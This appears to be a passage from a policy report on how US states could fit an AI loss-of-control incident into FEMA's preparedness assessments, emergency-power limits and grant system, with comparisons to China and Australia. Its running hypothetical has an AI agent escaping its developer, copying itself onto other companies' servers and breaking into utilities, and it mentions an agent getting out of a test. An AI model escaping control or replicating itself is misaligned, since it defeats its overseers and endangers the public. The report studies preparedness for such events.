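The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried that officials will claim emergency powers too easily. It cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and another 46 percent thought this at least moderately likely. With the public this fearful, a governor could declare an emergency before anything had happened. Many state laws define disasters broadly and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato notes that legislators wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

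It proposes three main limits. A declaration should rest on objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, not on public anxiety or a developer's unverified warning. The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short time, such as 14 days. Each declaration should have a fixed duration and a list of permitted powers, and every renewal should require new evidence and a new vote.

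Cato's evidence comes from COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which Cato thinks made the reforms needlessly partisan. This is a good reason to write the rules for AI before anyone needs them.

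The limit on permitted powers would do little harm in the hypothetical incident, because the government doesn't have to take over a data center or suspend unrelated laws to stop the copies. Hosting companies have to suspend some accounts and keep the data for investigators. A narrow list would also make it harder to order a developer to close its whole service, and that closure could disable offices like the state's 11 across the country.

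The objective trigger is harder to apply. Cato gives AI-based disruption of the power grid as a possible example, but on Saturday nothing had disrupted the grid, and on Tuesday morning nobody could yet prove that an AI system was responsible. Cato says its reforms would still let a governor respond in the first hours of a genuine crisis, but requiring independent findings could prevent that unless the law makes an exception. One solution is a short order, perhaps 72 hours long, based on the developer's own report that it has lost control of a copy. Officials would then need an independent finding to extend it. The developer's report is weak grounds for a statewide emergency but fairly good grounds for suspending a server that the developer says is running its stolen model.

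Fixed expiry dates conflict more directly with Gruetzemacher's rule that containment should last until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Suppose the governor declares an emergency and the last known copy of the agent stops on day 10. The state's stand-down measure requires 14 days without detected activity, which would end on day 24, but the legislature would have to vote by day 14. The only new evidence by then would be four such days. Legislators could conclude that containment had worked or that the agent was hiding, and no technical test would show which was true.

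They should decide which restrictions to keep by how much harm each would do if it continued. Suspending 40 rented accounts for another month inconveniences almost nobody, so those orders can stay in force on weak evidence. Keeping a developer's national service offline for a month could stop benefit payments and emergency translations in many states, so that order should lapse unless someone can show that the copies are still using the service.

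## Recording the gaps in the Stakeholder Preparedness Review

Each year, the invented state uses the SPR to estimate how much of each target it could meet today. Slides from the State of Oregon use the example of a person standing in a field to explain how the SPR differs from the THIRA. The THIRA describes the worst ball that could plausibly come at the person, such as a golf ball from behind on a dark, rainy night. The SPR estimates how likely the person is to catch it and what they would still need.

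CISA's *Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* divides the review into three steps. Officials assess their current capabilities and compare them with past ones, identify gaps and ways to address them, and describe how different funding sources helped.

Much of the information has to come from outside the state's emergency management agency. Oregon collects it by sending a yearly questionnaire to counties, some cities, tribal partners and state agencies. Its *2023 State Capability Assessment* is 74 pages long and covers 12 of the core capabilities. The invented state would also have to ask its two utilities and its hospital group.

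### The power gap

The state's target is to restore power to 400,000 customers within 72 hours. Suppose the utilities estimate that their crews could restore 250,000 in that time, mostly by operating substations by hand. The calculation is short:

- Gap: 400,000 − 250,000 = 150,000 customers.
- Capability level: 250,000 ÷ 400,000 = 62.5 percent.

FEMA also has jurisdictions report which capabilities they lost, sustained and built over the year. Suppose the utilities could have restored power to 270,000 customers a year ago. Since then, the retirement of several experienced operators has reduced that number by 40,000, and new portable switching equipment has added 20,000. The state therefore lost 40,000, sustained 230,000 and built 20,000, ending at 250,000. Reporting only the net loss of 20,000 would hide the effect of the retirements, which is the more worrying change.

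The estimate of 250,000 assumes that restored power stays on. If the state counted only customers who still had power 48 hours later, the figure might be 180,000 and the gap 220,000. FEMA's standard target doesn't include that condition, so the official gap would still be 150,000.

Jurisdictions also rate their confidence in their estimates. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024), they were least confident in their estimates for a few recovery tasks, including long-term housing and reopening businesses. The invented state should give its power estimate a low rating too, because its utilities have never restored service while an AI agent was in their control systems.

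### Filling in POETE

Officials then explain each gap under five headings: planning, organization, equipment, training and exercises (POETE). Organization mostly means staff and how they work together.

Suppose 270 of the 300 facilities in the state's Cybersecurity target had their plans reviewed this year. The gap is then 30 facilities, and the capability level is 90 percent. The table gives possible entries for both gaps.

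| Heading | Power: 150,000 customers short | Cybersecurity: 30 facilities short |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Restoration plans assume that a repaired line stays on | 30 facilities have an overdue plan review, and most plans assume a human intruder |
| Organization | The utilities have 60 operators who can run substations by hand and need 100 | Nobody on the state's cyber team has worked with AI agents |
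| Equipment | Crews cannot operate 25 substations without the network | 80 facilities keep network logs for less than three months |
| Training | Operators hired since 2020 have never run a substation by hand | Technicians have not practiced cancelling the accounts that programs use |
| Exercises | The last exercise ended as soon as the power came back | No exercise has included an AI developer or a hosting company |

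The power entries help explain the 150,000 figure, and training 40 more operators would reduce it. In Cybersecurity, only the 30 overdue reviews affect the reported figure. If the state trained every technician and extended the logs at all 80 facilities, it would still report 270 out of 300.

The state also has to describe how it plans to close each gap while maintaining the capability it already has. It might plan to train 20 operators a year for two years, though it would need to train more if existing operators kept retiring.

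The last step is to report what federal grants paid for. In the state assessments GAO examined for a December 2025 report, states marked each main FEMA preparedness grant as a primary source of funding for a capability, an additional source, or not a source. If a homeland security grant had helped buy the portable switching equipment, the invented state would mark that grant as an additional source for Infrastructure Systems.

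### Functions without a target

The SPR measures a shortfall against a target, so it cannot measure one for a function that has no target. The invented state has no ability to get a hosting company to shut down a copy of the agent, but its SPR shows no shortfall because it has no target for doing so.

The same is true of confirming that the event is over, and of most other functions that no agency is responsible for. A state could meet all 39 of FEMA's standard targets and report no numerical gap while five hosting companies were still running the agent.

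The existing targets show some of the problem, but it is easy to miss. The Operational Coordination target covers 40 partner organizations. If the state had working arrangements with all of them except the developer and the five hosting companies, it would report 34 out of 40, or 85 percent. That percentage gives the developer the same weight as a county agency, even though the six missing organizations are the ones best placed to find and stop the copies.

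The SPR has room for such gaps. Under the instructions on the form in CTCOG's *2025 SPR* (2025), officials should include, "as appropriate", shortfalls in parts of a core capability that its target doesn't cover. The invented state could therefore write under Planning that it has no procedure for asking hosting companies to confirm that a copy has stopped. It could also use its draft measures. If only 4 of the 11 state offices that depend on the developer's service could work without it, the state could record a gap of 7 offices.

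A state should use this exception, but "as appropriate" leaves the entry to the official's judgment, and the official has to think of the missing function with no target to prompt them. The entry also has to fit under an existing core capability. Written descriptions are also harder to combine than numbers. If twelve states each described the hosting problem in their own words, someone at FEMA would have to read all twelve entries and notice that they meant the same thing.

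Federal functions, such as notifying other countries, would be out of place in a state's review, but they could go in the National SPR, a federal self-assessment that FEMA has had since 2022. FEMA's 2024 report left out the preparedness of critical infrastructure owners and operators as beyond its scope, so a utility's own weaknesses would reach the national summary only through what a state or city reported.

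The 2024 report's main finding about AI is that it lets "determined adversaries" strike harder and with less warning. The report mentions cyberattacks, fake media, and help for non-experts who want to make chemical or biological weapons. These are all forms of misuse, so a state using the report as a guide to AI risks would probably add them to its existing terrorism and cyberattack entries.

### How far to trust the percentages

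FEMA released the 2024 report in January 2025, using data through the end of 2023. Average target achievement was lowest for Mass Care Services (59 percent), Housing, and Natural and Cultural Resources, and among the highest for Situational Assessment and Operational Communications. Within Infrastructure Systems, communities gave the highest priority to their gaps in power and communications.

Communities had named cyberattacks as the most likely threat every year since 2019. From 2020 to 2022 they also named cyberattacks as the hazard that most stressed their capabilities, but in 2023 earthquakes and hurricanes were the top two. FEMA still made Cybersecurity one of the report's four focus areas.

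GAO's report has more recent figures, from the 2024 self-assessments of ten states that had suffered major hurricanes, fires or floods. It covers the 15 capabilities used in disaster response, which do not include Cybersecurity. The table shows the results that matter most for the invented state. For every target listed, at least one state reported 100 percent.

| Target | Lowest state | Median |
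|---|---|---|
| Restore power | 20% | 88% |
| Restore communications | 0% | 91% |
| Deliver information to people affected | 25% | 88% |
| Deliver information to people with limited English | 20% | 88% |
| Coordinate with partner organizations | 65% | 100% |
| Provide emergency shelter | 0% | 61% |
| Triage and treat patients | 30% | 91% |

The invented state's 62.5 percent for power would be well below the median. The high medians can give too favorable an impression because few states met their targets in full. One state met 90 percent of its response targets, but five of the ten met fewer than 20 percent. GAO cautions that the ten states do not represent all 50.

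It also points out that states assess themselves against targets they set themselves. Adding a new hazard can therefore lower a state's result even when its capability hasn't changed. Suppose the invented state's worst power scenario had been an ice storm affecting 280,000 customers. It would have reported 89 percent. Adding the AI scenario raises the target to 400,000 and cuts the result to 62.5 percent with the same crews. An official who has to explain the figures to a governor might prefer to leave the AI scenario out, while one applying for a grant might welcome the bigger gap.

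In his critique *2024 National Preparedness Report*, emergency management practitioner Riecker (2025) calls the achievement figures "often the most subjective (and sometimes smoke and mirrors)" part of the process. He also complains that FEMA's report leaves out trend data, so readers have to check earlier editions to see that Mass Care Services has done badly for years.

The RAND study *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* supports some of this criticism. Its researchers reviewed completed assessments and heard from 259 people in 78 interviews and listening sessions. FEMA staff told them many jurisdictions provide solid data, but a significant proportion "merely guess at or even manipulate" theirs. State officials said local information becomes distorted when the state adds it together. The gaps that states reported in their SPRs aligned little with those of their own high-risk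 cities.

Evidence is mixed on whether anyone uses the results. In a survey after the SPR, respondents generally said they used the THIRA for planning and exercises, but in the interviews, state and local officials frequently said they used it only to get grants. The interviews seem more believable, since a jurisdiction has little reason to tell FEMA that it ignores a required assessment. Some officials also thought the work took more effort than it was worth.

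That effort is larger than FEMA's estimate of 347 hours per respondent suggests. The RAND researchers found that the states in their sample averaged more than 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time job. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because RAND's also covers the separate risk assessment for hazard mitigation plans and FEMA's average includes cities and tribes. But RAND concluded that FEMA's way of measuring the burden was probably flawed.

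RAND's most important finding for AI loss of control is that FEMA did not design either assessment to anticipate events that differ from the past. Among other changes, RAND recommended more tools and guidance on emerging risks.

Real disasters provide a partial check on states' ratings. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reports that some states lowered their ratings after a disaster showed they were less prepared than they had thought. North Carolina did this for housing in 2018, when it could not meet the immediate needs of people who had lost their homes. This kind of correction comes only after a disaster, and no state has been through an AI loss of control on the scale of the invented one, so states' first estimates for it could stay wrong for a long time.

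The older Cybersecurity ratings are also hard to compare with current figures. Until 2017, states and territories rated each capability on a five-point scale. GAO found that the share of Cybersecurity ratings in the lowest category, a 1 or 2, was 54 percent in 2013, 55 percent in 2014 and 46 percent in 2017. FEMA then switched to its count of plan reviews, so a state that rated itself 2 out of 5 in 2017 and reports 90 percent today may or may not have become better at removing intruders.

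In its 2018 report, FEMA listed Operational Coordination and Cybersecurity among five capabilities with persistent problems. Six years later, the median state in GAO's group rated itself at 100 percent for Operational Coordination. Coordination may have improved that much, or the standard target may be easy to meet on paper. An exercise with a developer and five hosting companies would quickly test which explanation is right.

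### What happens to a recorded gap

Gaps recorded in the SPR are supposed to influence how grant money is spent, but GAO's 2020 report found that the money often went elsewhere. From 2013 to 2018, jurisdictions put about 87 percent of $8.3 billion in FEMA preparedness grants into prevention, response and the capabilities that span all the mission areas, which already had the highest ratings. Recovery, which had some of the lowest ratings, received about 1 percent, or $78 million.

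Part of this has a reasonable explanation. Officials from New York, North Carolina and several local governments told GAO that they often used the grants to maintain capabilities they already had. A state that stops paying its warning staff will soon have a new gap. But if existing commitments absorb most of the money, little is left for a newly recorded AI gap. FEMA officials told GAO that they encouraged jurisdictions to work on low-rated capabilities and emerging threats such as cybersecurity, but that the existing grants would probably not be enough to close the known gaps.

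GAO mainly criticized FEMA for having known about many of these gaps since 2012 without working out what it would take to close them. It recommended that FEMA do so and tell Congress what resources governments at every level would need. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with this and three other recommendations. One of those was that FEMA decide which disasters to review first, since it had completed reviews of only 29 percent of disasters from 2017 through 2019.

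GAO's recommendations page records how FEMA responded:

- In January 2022 it issued guidance on which disasters to review first and how to share the findings.
- In June 2022 it launched a system for tracking the problems that those reviews identify.
- Also in 2022, it developed the National SPR, which led to a list of 24 national capability gaps.
- In December 2023 it drafted an investment strategy covering six of the 24. The White House budget office approved the strategy in May 2024.
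- It said it would cover the other 18 gaps in 2025 and 2026.

FEMA did what GAO had asked, and GAO closed all four recommendations. A plan with cost estimates is clearly better than a list. But it took four years from GAO's report to an approved strategy for a quarter of the gaps, some of which jurisdictions had first reported about a decade earlier. If an AI gap entered the system in the SPRs of December 2026 and moved at the same speed as those six did after GAO's report, it would have an approved investment strategy around the end of 2030, which still wouldn't guarantee funding.

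### The people who would do the work

Staff also need time to write any new SPR entry and then act on it. In October 2026, FEMA reported that state disaster agencies typically have too few staff and too little money, and that many rely heavily on federal help, according to Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*, which relays reporting by Politico. The finding is unlikely to be self-serving, because FEMA's leaders want states to take on more of the work.

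Days after that report, FEMA Administrator Cameron Hamilton told state officials at the annual meeting of the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA) to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help. "Every state must have the appropriate financial reserves," he said, so that recovery can start without waiting for a federal declaration. He hoped states would become so capable that there would be fewer declarations, and said changes to federal assistance could begin "in the next six months". An internal FEMA memo, which Politico also obtained, promised to strengthen state and local capacity.

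A fair argument for this policy is that a state has less reason to save if it expects Washington to pay. In 2012, GAO recommended changes so that FEMA would not pay for disasters that states could handle. But GAO also said that FEMA should phase in the change, and state officials have since told it that they would need time to budget and set up programs. In 2024, NEMA counted 27 states with their own public assistance program, which helps rebuild public facilities, and 16 with a program for individuals.

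Federal money also pays for many of the staff. Six states told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42 and 74 percent of their emergency management workforce. If the invented state's agency had 80 employees and fell within that range, grants would pay for about 34 to 59 of them. Small and rural local departments may have only one or two employees, who often have other duties.

The *2026 EMPG ROI Report* (2026), from NEMA and the US branch of the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM-USA), says the grant that supports much of this staffing matters more than ever because the federal government is giving states more responsibility while reducing its own role. The report is based on responses from 51 states and territories and more than 400 local agencies. Both groups have an interest in the grant because their members receive the money, but GAO's staffing figures also support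 their case.

Hamilton's policy would make an accurate SPR more valuable, since a state that has to manage alone needs to know what it can't do, but it would also leave staff less time to fill one in. The invented state can probably close the easiest gaps first. Someone could find out whom to call at the developer and the five hosting companies in a week or two. Adding the 40 substation operators would compete for resources with preparing for every storm and flood on the list.

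## Ways to change the framework and the objections

A state can work around many of these problems by adding its own measures and notes to FEMA's forms. Only federal officials can change the forms themselves, the definitions of the core capabilities or the federal cyber plan. The White House has been reviewing the preparedness system since March 2025.

### The federal review

President Trump ordered the review in *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order that made it national policy for states, local governments and individuals to play a larger part in preparedness. He gave his national security adviser until mid-November 2025 to review preparedness and response policy and recommend how to "move away from an all-hazards approach". The review includes Presidential Policy Directive 8, the 2011 directive that led to the *National Preparedness Goal*,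 so it could change the core capabilities. Trump also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes to six sets of federal "functions" that he considered overlapping and bureaucratic, but these do not include the core capabilities.

The order called for a National Resilience Strategy by June 2025, and the White House published it a year after that deadline. In the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), the White House argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". Its main objection is that disasters cost taxpayers more each year and that the federal government pays for even routine ones. The strategy mentions neither the core capabilities nor the THIRA.

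FEMA is still using the THIRA and the 32 core capabilities for now, while the White House considers whether to revise or replace the capabilities. The White House doesn't appear to have published a new list or a successor to the 2011 directive. In February 2026, FEMA proposed to extend the THIRA and SPR reporting tool "without change". In its grant notice that summer, FEMA still told states to build core capabilities in pursuit of the *National Preparedness Goal*. States also still use the two assessments, and Ready Alaska's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment* (2026) calls them the cornerstone of the state's preparedness strategy.

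A replacement might come from the FEMA Review Council's report of May 2026. The council wants a board of federal, state, local, tribal and territorial officials to set national minimum standards for response and recovery capabilities, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary for special-purpose local governments. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) adds that the council would expand federal cyber and AI operations. None of this is policy yet. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reports that at least half of the recommendations need Congress to act, and the council wants to phase them in over two to three years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

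A state that files its next full THIRA in December 2028 might therefore have to use different categories. The exercise itself is less likely to be dropped, because the Post-Katrina Act requires states to report their current and target capability levels whatever the categories are called. The invented state should write AI measures that would make sense under any category, such as "Confirm within 12 hours that a listed copy has stopped."

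#### What "risk-informed" would mean for AI

The White House wants to replace the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one, in which officials quantify risks and spend where the return is highest. This could make AI loss of control harder to plan for. Suppose a state estimates a 10 percent chance each year of a storm that would cost $500 million, an expected annual loss of $50 million. It also estimates that an AI incident would cost $1 billion, but its experts put the annual probability anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent. The expected annual loss from the AI incident would be between $1 million and $50 million, so it could rank equal to the storm or far below it. Under FEMA's current rules, the state can list the hazard without agreeing on a probability.

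The executive order also calls for a National Risk Register, which will quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. Officials could read that phrase broadly, but read literally it would exclude accidents such as an AI agent getting out of a misconfigured test, the kind of incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The register was due in November 2025, and the White House still described it as a future step in June 2026. Adding the word "accidental" now would be much easier than arguing later about what the phrase covers.

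### The 2015 revision

The federal government has changed the list of core capabilities once, in 2015. The first edition of the *National Preparedness Goal*, from September 2011, had 31. FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal, Second Edition*, an information sheet on what was new, explains that FEMA and its partners reviewed the existing capabilities in the light of real events and the findings of the National Preparedness Report. They added one, Fire Management and Suppression, and renamed four:

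| 2011 title | 2015 title |
|---|---|
| Threats and Hazard Identification | Threats and Hazards Identification |
| Public and Private Services and Resources | Logistics and Supply Chain Management |
| On-scene Security and Protection | On-scene Security, Protection, and Law Enforcement |
| Public Health and Medical Services | Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services |

They also revised or expanded several definitions. The description of Prevention put more emphasis on imminent terrorist threats, which is the opposite of the change needed to cover AI loss of control.

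In a post about the 2015 *National Preparedness Goal*, Riecker interpreted three of the changes as recognition for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, whose work had been hard to see in the earlier list. Fire, for example, was not a new hazard. He also asked why Cybersecurity had not become a common capability, like Planning, since the new text described it as relevant to every mission area. As of 2026, Cybersecurity still belongs only to the Protection mission area.

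Fire Management and Suppression is a core capability tied to one hazard. This precedent helps answer the possible objection that an AI capability would be too specific, since core capabilities are supposed to serve in any emergency. But thousands of fire departments were already doing the work when FEMA added that capability, while nobody has the job of stopping copies of an AI agent on other companies' servers.

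### Five possible changes

The times in this table are rough estimates based on how long similar federal work has taken.

| Change | Who can make it | Likely time | Gaps it would close | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state lists the hazard | The state's emergency management agency | Months for notes in the SPR; December 2028 for a full THIRA entry | Fallbacks for suspended AI services, account resets, contacts at the developer | Everything that happens on servers in other states |
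| FEMA adds a national scenario | FEMA, with other federal agencies | 1 to 2 years | Shared impact figures, and entries that FEMA can compare | No new duty or power for anyone |
| The cyber plan gains an AI annex | CISA, with the FBI and other agencies | 1 to 2 years | Who takes the first call, asks hosting companies about copies and closes the incident | Power to order a stop |
| Officials reword the definitions | The President, through the FEMA Administrator | Months to draft, but the White House review may delay it | Forensic work when there is no terrorist, and detection when there is no malice | The terrorism condition on grants |
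| A 33rd core capability | The President, through the FEMA Administrator; FEMA then writes targets | 2 to 5 years | A visible gap in every state's SPR | Somebody able to close it |

#### A state acts alone

This is the quickest change, and it needs nobody's approval. The invented state could write its scenario this winter, test its 11 offices without the AI service in the spring and describe the results in its SPR in December 2027. A single entry would have little influence in Washington, but notes from a dozen states about the same missing function would be useful evidence. When FEMA revised the list in 2015, it drew on the National Preparedness Report, which draws on the SPRs.

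The weakness is that each state would do the work separately. One state might assume that an AI system could disable 5 percent of its hospitals while its neighbor assumed 50 percent, and there would be no way to tell which estimate was more accurate.

#### A national scenario

FEMA could publish one AI loss of control scenario with common figures, as it did for a pandemic. Each state would then assume that the same share of its hospitals is disrupted. A common scenario would also discourage states from assuming that the incident will happen somewhere else.

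FEMA would have to depart from its 2019 method, which left out technological hazards, national knock-on effects and continuity of government. It would also have to justify the scenario despite the administration's strategy, which rejects "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Staffing may be the biggest constraint. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warns that staff cuts and poor planning may affect the agency's readiness for its main job, and work on a new scenario would have to come after that job. A university or national laboratory could do most of the modeling and leave FEMA to review it.

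#### An annex to the cyber plan

An annex would help with more of the unowned functions than any other change. It could name the office that takes a developer's first call and require that office to warn states at risk. It could also specify who asks the hosting companies about copies each day and who decides that the incident is over. These instructions wouldn't need a new law because they direct federal agencies to do work they are already allowed to do, but an order binding on a hosting company would need one.

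CISA's slow progress in updating the 2016 plan is discouraging, but it also means that CISA could add an annex before it finishes.

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) makes a serious argument that AI incidents in Australia don't belong in a cyber plan at all. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The article argues that when a model escapes its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from what the model does, and no system has been compromised. That is true of a model that only persuades people, but less true of the invented incident, in which the agent broke into two utilities. The article's stronger point is that a cyber team's contact list may not include an AI developer or a data center operator, though an annex could fix that with a page of phone numbers.

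#### Rewording the definitions

By law, the President sets the *National Preparedness Goal* through the FEMA Administrator, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial guide to federal law. Congress doesn't have to vote on its wording. The edits to the Cybersecurity capability would be small. Its detection target could refer to "unauthorized activity" instead of "malicious activity", and its operations target could cover "malicious actors and systems acting without authorization".

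Prevention is harder to change because FEMA sharpened its focus on terrorism in 2015 and would probably resist broadening it again. FEMA would have some reason to resist, since a mission area that covers everything gives police little guidance. A better fix is to leave Prevention alone and add Forensics and Attribution to Protection too, since three other capabilities already belong to both. Analysts could then keep working under the capability after ruling out a terrorist.

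New wording would not release much grant money, because the Homeland Security Act would still require a link to terrorism. FEMA also reserves at least 35 percent of each state's allocation for law enforcement work to prevent terrorism.

#### A 33rd core capability

The new capability could be called Containment of Autonomous Systems. Its definition might be: "Locate software that is acting outside human direction, stop it, and confirm its removal, working with its developer and the companies whose computers run it." This would include searching for copies, and it would apply to a runaway trading program as well as a language model.

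The main benefit would come in the SPR, where every state and territory would have to report how many hosting companies it could reach and how fast. In the first year, all 56 would probably report zero. That might embarrass Congress into acting, or the results might sit in a database for a decade, like some of the recovery gaps that GAO found. Meanwhile, each state would have to explain a result it had no power to change.

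Timing is another drawback. If the White House revised the *Goal* in 2027 and FEMA wrote a standard target by mid-2028, states could use it in the THIRAs due that December. If either step took six months longer, most states would first set the target in 2031, unless FEMA told them to do it sooner. FEMA would also have to change its reporting form to include the target, and it had to invite 60 days of public comment just to keep the current form.

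An easier option is to add a target to an existing capability. FEMA has 39 standard targets, and a fortieth, under Operational Coordination, could count the developers and hosting companies with which a state has a tested procedure for stopping a copy of an AI system. This would show much the same gap without revising the *National Preparedness Goal*.

The changes work best in order: states should write their own entries now, and CISA should add an annex while its plan is still a draft. The rewording and the fortieth target can follow once the White House finishes its review. A 33rd capability makes sense only after Congress or the President has given some agency the duty and the means to stop an AI system, because until then it would measure states on a job that isn't theirs.

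### China and Australia

China added "artificial intelligence security" to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, listing it for monitoring and prevention alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are thinking about catastrophes and not only faulty software.

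The details are in a separate guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Most of the practical work falls to AI service providers, which are supposed to prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong and assess their own response afterwards. Before public-facing services are released, the Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, registers them and requires them to pass a security assessment.

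The Strategist's description of China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis is generous, because the plan consists of an entry on a list and a technical guide. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped and find that current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guide is for service providers, so it helps least in the invented incident, where the copies run on servers that the developer can't reach.

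Australia's National AI Plan, from December 2025, instead commits the government to handling AI incidents within the existing Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. The framework assigns each listed hazard a lead and a national plan. For cyber incidents, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. AI is not listed, so the same minister and department would probably handle an AI incident by default.

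Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that works on large-scale risks, propose a separate category and a dedicated plan in their article for The Strategist, reprinted in Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. Under their plan, the Australian government's National Coordination Mechanism would bring together AI companies, data center operators and outside experts. Officials would agree beforehand on who could authorize each measure, from restricting access to a model to isolating the affected systems. The foreign affairs and defence departments would handle contact with other governments, especially the United States, since the model and its developer would often be abroad.

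| Country | Where AI fits | Government's part | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No separate category; usually a cyber incident | The Justice Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office divide the federal response | Developers contain their own systems and report under a few state laws |
| China | A named area in the national emergency plan | The regulator assesses services before release; TC260 writes the guidance | Service providers prepare, monitor, respond and review |
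| Australia today | No separate category; probably a cyber incident | The cybersecurity minister leads and Home Affairs coordinates | They have no settled place in the arrangements |
| Australia as proposed | A named category with its own plan | The National Coordination Mechanism convenes everyone; officials agree in advance who authorizes what | Developers and data centers carry out the agreed measures |

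Australia's framework has an advantage over the American one because adding a hazard to it means choosing somebody to lead. A US state can list AI loss of control in its THIRA without making anyone responsible for it. Even so, Grundy and Sadler don't name the minister who should lead, and they acknowledge that the government may need to extend its infrastructure laws to the companies that supply computing power. Listing the hazard would make those questions harder to avoid, but somebody would still have to answer them.

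### Objections to a separate AI entry

The obvious objection is the White House's warning about speculative scenarios. Nobody has seen an AI system black out a city, and a state that plans for one may be neglecting floods that come every spring. The break-ins of 2026 are only a partial answer, since they did little damage. A better reply is that much of the preparation would be useful even if the hazard never appeared. Substation operators who can work by hand are useful after any cyberattack, and a translation office that can cope without its AI supplier is better off in an ordinary outage. The state would have wasted only a scenario, some phone numbers and perhaps a day's exercise. The objection does hold against anything much larger, such as a state buying its own tools to hunt for AI agents.

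Others would say that all-hazards planning already covers the problem. It covers most of the consequences, but not an adaptive opponent or the task of stopping one. Supporters of an AI entry still shouldn't cite the White House's criticism of all-hazards planning, because the White House wants fewer unlikely scenarios.

The objection about skill and money is the hardest to answer. An AI entry would give state agencies another duty when they are already short of both and federal help has become less dependable. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) counted 118 days of shutdowns at the Department of Homeland Security, during which online training and reimbursements stopped. In February, FEMA (2026) suspended its national training division's courses, except those that directly supported the soccer World Cup. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on FEMA Review Council Report* (House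 Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the council's plans would give states more duties without the money to carry them out.

Adding an AI scenario to the THIRA needn't cost much. FEMA puts the staff cost of the THIRA and SPR at about $5.6 million a year for 256 respondents, or $22,000 each. States probably spend far more than that average. RAND researchers found a figure of 2,000 hours a year, which comes to about $125,000 at FEMA's hourly rate. If an AI scenario added a tenth to the work, it would cost a state around $12,500. Closing the gaps would cost much more, but federal money might help. Nevada officials expect the federal government to emphasize emerging threats and to pay for building capabilities, not sustaining them. That would hurt a state trying to keep its existing staff but slightly favor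 a new project. A small state could sensibly make the phone list and run the one-day test, then wait for a national scenario before doing more.

Many emergency managers would also object that the job belongs to the federal government or the developers. They are right about stopping the system. The White House wants federal agencies to concentrate on "events no state can manage alone", and copies of an agent on servers in five states are a good example. Developers are the only people who know how their models work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading control. Zhang and colleagues want China to require similar policies, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

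But a developer can't open a shelter in January, and a federal agency won't know which state offices use AI to translate warnings. The state has to do both, whoever is to blame. This objection is about how to divide the work, and it supports the cyber annex more than it counts against a short state entry.

The last worry is that a governor could use the new label to justify emergency powers. A THIRA entry has no legal force, so adding one wouldn't declare an emergency or suspend any law. But a governor who wanted to shut down a data center for political reasons might point out that the state's own experts had listed AI as a threat, and a court might give that some weight.

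Vague wording would make this worse. In China, generative AI services must pass a security assessment before release that also covers whether they uphold "core socialist values", so the same procedure is used to control both safety and speech. The Strategist's examples of loss of control include AI systems that spread inflammatory content, which an official could stretch to cover a chatbot that criticizes him. The invented state can avoid much of the problem by keeping to a definition whose conditions officials can check. Its entry should also state that listing the hazard is not a finding that an emergency exists or is imminent. A governor who wanted special powers would then have to show that a particular system was out of control, and legislators could ask the operator whether that was true.
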